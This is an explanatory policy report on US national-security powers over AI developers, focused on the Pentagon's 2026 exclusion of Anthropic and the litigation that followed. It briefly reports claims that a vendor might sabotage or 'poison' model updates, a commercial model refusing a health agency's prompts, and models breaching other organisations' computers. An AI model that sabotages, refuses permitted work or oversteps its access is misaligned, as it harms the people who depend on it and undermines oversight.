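# National-security powers over AI companies, and who protects the public when regulators do not act

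## The powers a government has over an AI developer, and the gap in public protection

A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US government buys these companies' products, tests their models, limits what they may share with foreigners, and can sue them if they deceive their customers. In 2026 officials relied mainly on powers that Congress had written to deal with war, espionage and foreign adversaries. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from one of Anthropic's models. During the same months, no federal agency was responsible for protecting the public from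 the most capable AI systems.

### Regulators, buyers and security authorities

A regulator works under a statute that says whom it must protect and what it may demand. People debating AI regulation usually compare it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested an FDA-style approach to AI models in the spring of 2026 and met resistance from technology companies and colleagues, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

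Federal agencies normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when they make rules for a whole industry. They publish a draft rule, take comments from anyone, and publicly explain the final version. A company that thinks the agency ignored the evidence can ask a court to throw out the rule. The process often takes years, which is a drawback when new AI models appear every few months, but it lets everyone read a rule before it takes effect and learn the reasons for it.

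A government owes outsiders much less when it acts as a buyer. It negotiates terms with a supplier, the terms bind only that supplier, and either side can walk away. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rests on this buyer's role. It argues that the armed forces answer to Congress, the courts and the chain of command, so a vendor should not decide what they may lawfully do. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) take this argument and Anthropic's reply equally seriously. Anthropic replied that it objected to only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans without warrants and fully autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. Contract terms like these can incidentally protect the public, but the public is not a party to the contract, and the two sides can drop the terms whenever they both want to.

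National-security officials can do much more than decline to buy a company's products. Congress gives them wide discretion because a hostile state may move fast, and lets them rely on secret evidence because publishing it could reveal how American intelligence agencies obtained it. The affected company may never see that evidence. Judges also tend to defer to these officials. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court observed that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national-security matters unless Congress has provided otherwise. But courts do sometimes intervene, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Anthropic relied on that precedent when it sued the government in March 2026.

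Officials can move from one of these roles to another. Lee and colleagues describe how the Pentagon went from contract talks to a 72-hour ultimatum and then a procurement blacklist, with no draft rule and no vote in Congress. They call the ultimatum probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That is debatable, since the ultimatum concerned one company and an earlier order by President Biden reached every developer above a certain size. Their point about procedure is harder to dispute. The Pentagon was trying to change how a company designed its product, which is ordinarily a regulator's job, and it skipped the steps that let outsiders see and contest a regulator's decision.

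### Who holds which power in the United States

| Body | Role towards a developer | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Buyer and security authority | Negotiate contracts, exclude a supplier from military systems, put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Its task is defence, and consumers fall outside it |
| National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic-intelligence agency | Security tester | Assess how well a model can hack | Companies submit models voluntarily |
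| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Security authority | Require permission before a technology goes to certain foreign countries or persons (export control) | Its statute concerns foreign access and has no safety standard for domestic use |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce | Tester | Examine models under agreements with their developers | It cannot compel anyone |
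| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Regulator | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices | It has no power to approve a model before release |
| Congress | Lawmaker | Create agencies, fund them, summon witnesses | It needs a majority in both houses and, usually, the president's signature |
| The states | Lawmakers and regulators | Require published safety plans and incident reports | Staff, money and reach beyond their borders are short |
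| The courts | Check on all the others | Block unlawful orders, award damages | Somebody has to sue first |

CAISI's work most resembles a safety regulator's, but it has the least legal power. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let CAISI test their models for national-security risks before release. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and is not a regulator. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that President Trump put the NSA in charge of the voluntary review of frontier models he ordered in June 2026. Trump also gave his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a part in deciding which models the review covers. CSIS took this as a sign that political judgement would outrank technical expertise in that choice.

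A White House task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", now sits above these bodies. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The country's main consumer-protection official therefore ranks below an intelligence official on the force. The force works by agreement with companies. In December it got six of them to promise to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises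 are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

No federal statute makes any agency responsible for the safety of frontier models. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals in Congress that would each create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department, but none was law. Congress has passed AI legislation on other subjects. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images posted without the subject's consent. The defence authorisation act for 2026 covers how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI themselves (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

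The administration defends this policy, arguing that the United States leads in AI partly because it has refused to overregulate the industry, and that slowing down would give China the advantage. After meeting company chiefs in September 2026, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who put AI to bad use (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had argued the opposite in a joint letter to the Senate. They said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for binding government standards.

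Much of this disagreement is about whether the danger comes from criminals who misuse a model or from developers who lose control of their own systems. Police and prosecutors are a sensible answer to criminal misuse, though they mostly act after the harm is done. They are less suited to dealing with a developer's loss of control. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) noted that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had breached other organisations' computers. In those cases, an outside check would have been most useful before the test began.

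### From the Biden order to December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require every large AI developer to report its biggest training runs and its safety test results to the government. The order gave no one the power to stop a release. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That ended the government's legal right to the information. The government kept the testing institute that the Commerce Department had set up under Biden, and later renamed it CAISI.

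The revocation came on 20 January 2025, the renaming in June and the administration's AI Action Plan in July. On 11 December Trump issued an order against state AI laws that he considered excessive; Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) discusses it alongside the earlier orders. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Trump signed the order on voluntary review on 2 June, and the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 followed on 12 June. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to users whom the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) treats this as part of a wider shift. Members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according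 to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Officials finished the framework for the voluntary review in early August, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, the Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October, and the White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December.

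### No power, no capacity, or no will

Regulators may fail to act for several reasons, and the remedies differ. An agency may have no power to act, in which case only a new law will help. It may have the power but lack the staff, money or expertise to use it. Or it may be able to act but choose not to, in which case the remedy is political pressure, a lawsuit or different leadership.

CAISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The powers of the executive branch as a whole are less clear. In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed on Lawfare, a legal publication, why the executive lacked clear authority to make companies submit their models for vetting before release. Within weeks the administration had achieved much the same effect by other means. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary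 licensing regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The first think tank leans right and the second leans left, so their agreement carries some weight. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied this description, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

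Limits on a government's legal authority can therefore constrain it less in practice than on paper, at least until someone goes to court. A challenger would have arguments to make. Bullock considers the authority behind the Fable decision potentially questionable. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&amp;D* that restricting the release of an open model would be a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it happens, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

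New York's law on frontier models lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency can supervise software companies in California as closely as the US Commerce Department could. He therefore argues for starting early at the federal level. In his view, AI might have grave security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, only the federal government has the resources for it, and nobody can assemble a competent agency in a few months. A weakness of this argument is that it assumes an agency able to regulate AI will also be willing to. Bullock concedes this, noting that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

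An agency's choice not to act is the hardest of these situations to prove, because agencies seldom announce one. The FTC is the agency to examine, since it can already sue a company that deceives its customers, whatever the product. In his December 2025 order, Trump assumed that this power covers AI. He told the FTC's chairman to explain how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse. The omission is weak evidence, because remarks to reporters are loose and Trump put the FTC's chairman on the task force five days later. The cases the commission brings, and those it passes over when the facts would support them, would be better evidence.

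Congress has to be judged separately because it has the power to create a regulator. Agencies such as CAISI have no regulatory power because Congress has failed to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills came out of committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive", and Trump opposed legislation.

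### Four questions to ask of every power

Officials have used or proposed instruments that differ widely in form, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: who decides, on what evidence, who can check the decision, and whom it protects. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* applies a similar test to the unpublished review framework, asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out basic facts such as which models the framework covers.

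The choice of who decides whether a company is a security risk depends partly on rank and expertise, and partly on who has a stake in the outcome. A defence secretary in a contract dispute with a company has a stake in finding that company a risk. An official without that stake could reach the same finding and persuade more people. Some of the evidence has to stay secret, because a published test of hacking ability would also help hackers, but officials can still publish the threshold at which a model becomes subject to review. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* found in June 2026 a run of interventions in particular companies with no clear rules behind them, which leaves other companies to guess how they will be treated.

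A check on government power requires someone with the standing to object and enough information to object well. A company can sue, but it may not want to antagonise a government that is also its customer. Members of the public usually cannot sue over a decision that was never addressed to them, and Congress cannot question a framework it has not seen. An unchecked decision is not necessarily wrong. Bullock allows that the export controls on Fable may have been justified, but objects that the government improvised them and gave the company no due process.

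It is easy to misjudge whom a power protects, because the safety of the state and the safety of the public partly overlap. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the hands of a foreign intelligence service or a domestic criminal, and keeping it from both benefits the public, whatever the statute was for. But if the Pentagon removes a supplier from its own networks because it considers the supplier's model unsafe, the supplier can still sell that model to hospitals, banks and schools.

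## Excluding a company from government supply

The Pentagon needs no special power to stop buying from a company. Ordinary procurement rules let it end a contract for its own convenience, refuse to award the next one, or agree with a main contractor to drop a subcontractor. In serious cases, it can debar a company (ban it from federal contracts) after giving it notice and a formal chance to object. Anthropic lists these tools in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, and accepts that the Pentagon may use them.

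A supply-chain risk designation is a harsher step. Officials formally find that buying from a supplier endangers government systems, and can then bar it from supplying the government, either directly or as a subcontractor. Two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, allow this. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic on 3 March 2026.

### Section 3252: adversaries and military systems

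Congress wrote the older law in 2010, when it worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its own purchases. The law, Section 3252 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), defines the danger as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on the system or to block, disrupt or degrade its operation. National security systems include those that serve intelligence work, the command of forces or weapons.

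The defence secretary, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, must first consult procurement officials or other relevant staff. The secretary must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Finally, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress, and in some cases the intelligence committees. The notice must summarise the risk assessment, describe the less intrusive measures considered and explain why they were rejected. Members can ask questions about the notice, but the statute does not let them veto the exclusion.

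He may then reject the supplier for failing standards or ratings that deal with supply-chain risk, or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. These powers apply only to purchases for national security systems. He may also keep his reasons secret if he finds that disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them, and the statute then bars the courts from reviewing his actions under that authority. In Anthropic's case, the government put its whole file on the public docket.

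Section 3252 does not require anyone to warn the supplier or hear its side before excluding it. Until December 2024, two senior Pentagon officials had to jointly recommend the exclusion, relying on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then deleted that requirement, but the Pentagon's regulations still contained it in 2026.

### Section 4713: any person and most technology

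The second law, Section 4713 in the U.S. Code, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Anthropic's brief, Congress had in mind Kaspersky, a Russian security-software firm with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecoms makers Huawei and ZTE. But the law's wording is broader than those examples. The head of any executive agency can use it, and it covers information technology in general, including cloud services. It refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary", the term in Section 3252, and adds "otherwise manipulate" to the list of things that person might do. Much of the litigation has been about whether those words cover a supplier that openly insists on its own terms.

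The wider scope comes with a chance for the supplier to respond. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the supplier, gives its reasons so far as security allows, and allows 30 days for a reply. The agency head must consider any reply and consult the chief information security officer before finding in writing that the action is necessary and that no milder alternative is available. The agency head must also state which purchases the finding covers, notify Congress, and review the finding every year. The agency head has one extra sanction, declaring the supplier not "responsible" and so unfit to hold a contract. The supplier can challenge the exclusion within 60 days, but only in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington.

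If the agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, he may decide before notifying the supplier or Congress. He has 60 days to use the power. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, he must complete the steps he put off, consider the supplier's response, and change the decision if the response warrants it. He must also report the exclusions themselves to Congress within seven days.

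A finding under Section 4713 binds only the agency that makes it. It can still lead to exclusion by other agencies, because the 2018 act also created a council of agencies that shares information about risky suppliers and can recommend orders excluding a supplier across the government. Anthropic wrote in its brief that it knew of no earlier use of Section 4713 and only one public use of the wider act, against a Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised.

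### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what happened next is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

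Claude's usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited the two disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would itself select a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and fire. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

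In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

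Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December until early March. The two men were courteous and exchanged draft language, but the public tone was sharper. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

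Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who attended, whose account the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the company's concerns were understandable and that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

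At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He also barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and called the decision final.

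The paperwork followed, starting with a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on Monday 2 March. The next day two senior officials recommended designation and Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March (6 March according to Anthropic's brief), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Anthropic first saw the reasons for its designation on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

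Hegseth justified using the emergency procedure in Section 4713 in a single sentence that restated the legal test. Anthropic argues that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon had known of the two limits for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for six months. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that software built into military systems takes time to replace, even when the need is urgent. That would explain the slow removal, but not why Anthropic couldn't have had its 30 days to respond while the Pentagon planned it.

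### What the Michael memorandum argued

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael's four pages contain the government's entire rationale. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also described how, in his view, a manageable contract dispute had grown into an unacceptable threat:

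- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

The technical claim was the weakest. A Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that the company might shut off access during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. This is a more serious worry, because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the Pentagon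 decides when to install one. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

Michael later explained the claim about an approval role. He declared that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If they did, his alarm is understandable, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in operational decisions. The incident during the military operation was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

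The remaining issue is trust, which Michael was judging while he negotiated with the company. The Pentagon's regulations gave the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who was not involved in the talks. Michael declared that his own office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025. Neither Michael in his memorandum nor Hegseth in his letters to Congress discussed any milder measure the Pentagon had considered, such as simply ending the contract.

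### What the posts announced and what the statutes allow

Most people learned of the exclusion from the two posts, which went much further than either statute.

| Who would have to stop | The posts of 27 February | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | All use, after six months | Purchases for national security systems | Purchases of information technology generally |
| Military contractors, in their Pentagon work | All dealings with Anthropic | Subcontracts for national security systems | Subcontracts in technology purchases that the finding covers |
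| Military contractors, in their other business | All dealings with Anthropic | No power | No power |
| Civilian agencies | All use, at once | No power | Each agency head must make a separate finding, or officials must issue a wider order through the council |

The gap is widest in the third row. A company that made aircraft parts for the Air Force and used Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails would have broken the order in Hegseth's post, although no statute let him give it. Government lawyers conceded in court that he lacked the authority and argued that the post should therefore not be read literally, yet they declined to agree to an injunction against it. A contractor reading the post on the evening of 27 February could not safely guess which part the Pentagon would enforce. The Pentagon chooses its contractors and could quietly pass over one that had ignored the secretary.

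The removal order of early March was narrower than the posts, but it covered all Pentagon systems, not only the national security systems that Section 3252 is about. The Section 4713 finding therefore has the greater practical effect for contractors. Judge Lin set aside the posts' directives and the Section 3252 designation in August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion in September.

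### Who should set the limits on military use

The strongest statement of the Pentagon's position is in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, focused on the product rather than the contract. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles that the company calls a constitution, and Amodei has described the model as having its own "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On this view, the Pentagon could get the contract wording it wanted and still not know how the model would behave in combat.

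Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government in the litigation. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. This objection has force, because an army that builds its planning around a tool cannot easily adapt if it learns in the middle of a war that the maker reads the contract differently.

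There is little evidence of actual failures, however. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. That version refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic trains a separate version for national security customers, partly so that it handles classified material that the commercial one may refuse.

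Anthropic's first argument is that Claude was not reliable enough to fire weapons without a human in charge. A model that misidentifies a target may kill civilians or American troops. Amodei told Michael in January that the limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Any manufacturer may decline to sell its product for a job it thinks the product will fail at. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with holding the military hostage. In its brief, the company adds that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly.

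This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a complaint about reliability. But its main objection was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and it would apply even if Claude worked perfectly. Hegseth's complaint that a company was putting its own policy above the law is therefore more persuasive here, even to someone who shares Anthropic's view of surveillance.

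The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, wants Congress to set the rule instead of leaving it to either side. "All lawful uses" protects the public only as far as the law does, and if Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, the phrase permits many uses that voters might reject. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, and the Pentagon could avoid them by buying from a competitor. A statute would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and members of Congress would have to vote on it in public. Until Congress acts, however, the decision rests with whichever side has more bargaining power.

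OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked to the news site The Information, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon claimed to have agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so his description should be treated with some caution. Hegseth's January policy covered every AI contract, which suggests that OpenAI accepted any lawful use as the basic standard. If OpenAI's safety layer could ever block a lawful order, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic. Otherwise, the two companies took quite different positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

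### Effects on agencies, contractors and Anthropic

Federal agencies began to act on Trump's post the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause all agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. None of these agencies had itself found that Claude was unsafe.

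Contractors were in a harder position because they had to work out what the order meant. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

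Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against those figures, but they are the company's own forecast, and the measures never took full effect. Judge Lin suspended the directives in the posts and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. Government lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and told her that agencies had not terminated its federal contracts. Anthropic's brief in Washington, however, lists the $200 million agreement as cancelled.

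The Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing one company's financial loss against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors may well find this simpler than keeping Claude out of their Pentagon work alone, so the exclusion could bring about part of the wider boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

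Other suppliers may also change how they negotiate. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that openly stated licence terms can now count as a security threat. Software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products, but one that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason not to mention a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon would lose from that silence too, since the maker often knows a model's weaknesses best.

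Meanwhile the government wanted Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before announcing on 7 April that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei had talks at the White House about working together on it. News outlets reported at about the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were already deploying it. Judge Lin noted that the government had submitted nothing to explain why it would collaborate with a company it believed to be an intolerable risk. Hegseth's determination covered all of Anthropic's products and did not distinguish between finding software flaws and guiding weapons. Such a distinction could have explained the collaboration, because a supplier might be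 acceptable for the first job and not the second.

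## How courts have reviewed the exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 can challenge the decision only in the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so a company excluded under it can sue in a federal district court, as it could over most agency decisions. Anthropic chose the district court in San Francisco, its home city, which could also hear its complaints about Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

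The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reviews the California court's decisions. The D.C. Circuit is itself an appeals court, so only its full bench or the Supreme Court can overturn a decision by three of its judges. The California court and the D.C. Circuit did not have to follow each other's decisions, and they disagreed about some of the same events.

### The injunction of 26 March

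Judge Rita Lin in California ruled first. She issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place until the court can decide the case. It restored the situation that existed before the two posts of 27 February and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by any lawful route. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, as the text is titled online, opens with the "important public debate" over whether Claude is ready for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which the order did not settle.

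The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction, and it complied for five months. This counted against the government in August, when it asked Lin to delay her final order by seven days. She refused because it had already had ample time to identify any harm from the injunction.

### Whether the government punished speech

On 27 August, Lin issued a 59-page final judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, deciding the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures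 anyway, not merely that it could have.

Government lawyers argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining positions as speech on matters of public concern. She reasoned that limits on the military use of frontier models are also a matter of public concern.

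The judge cited the officials' words as evidence of motive. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the quarrel became public, although the company's terms had included its two limits for two years.

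The government's best answer was that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term had caused the exclusion, and that a silent refusal would have had the same result. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had written in another filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that Anthropic therefore could not have avoided the punishment by signing on 27 February, so its refusal to sign did not explain the punishment. This argument is clever but not conclusive, because the Pentagon might have taken the refusal as a sign of how Anthropic would behave later, and a reluctant signature would not have changed that.

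The government and Lin also interpreted Michael's email of 4 March differently. In it, he told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers said that officials who wanted to punish speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin saw a courteous private negotiation alongside a public punishment. She concluded that officials objected to the publicity and would quietly have done business with Anthropic after making an example of it.

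A government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Courts then weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well, under the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that the test did not apply, because a ban across every agency and a boycott by military contractors went far beyond ending a contract. She applied it anyway, in case a higher court disagreed, and Anthropic still won. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no when she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

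### Notice, adversaries and missing steps

Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, the government must generally warn a company and hear its side before taking away something the company has a legal right to. A disparaging statement by an official does not trigger this protection by itself. Lin found that Anthropic had been disparaged and had also lost its right to compete for federal work. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and the court held that the Pentagon should first have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond.

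A warning could have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. Lin accepted that an emergency, or a hostile foreign target, may justify acting without one. But the government had not shown an emergency, and it could hardly claim a need for secrecy because it had published its whole file.

Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" as Congress had used the word in Section 3252. The statute is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She pointed to the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". If a supplier could join that group by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly, she wrote, the limits on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

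The government argued in reply that ordinary procurement rules could not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Michael had not given this reason at the time, and Lin doubted it was true, because a debarred company is already barred from most subcontracts above $45,000.

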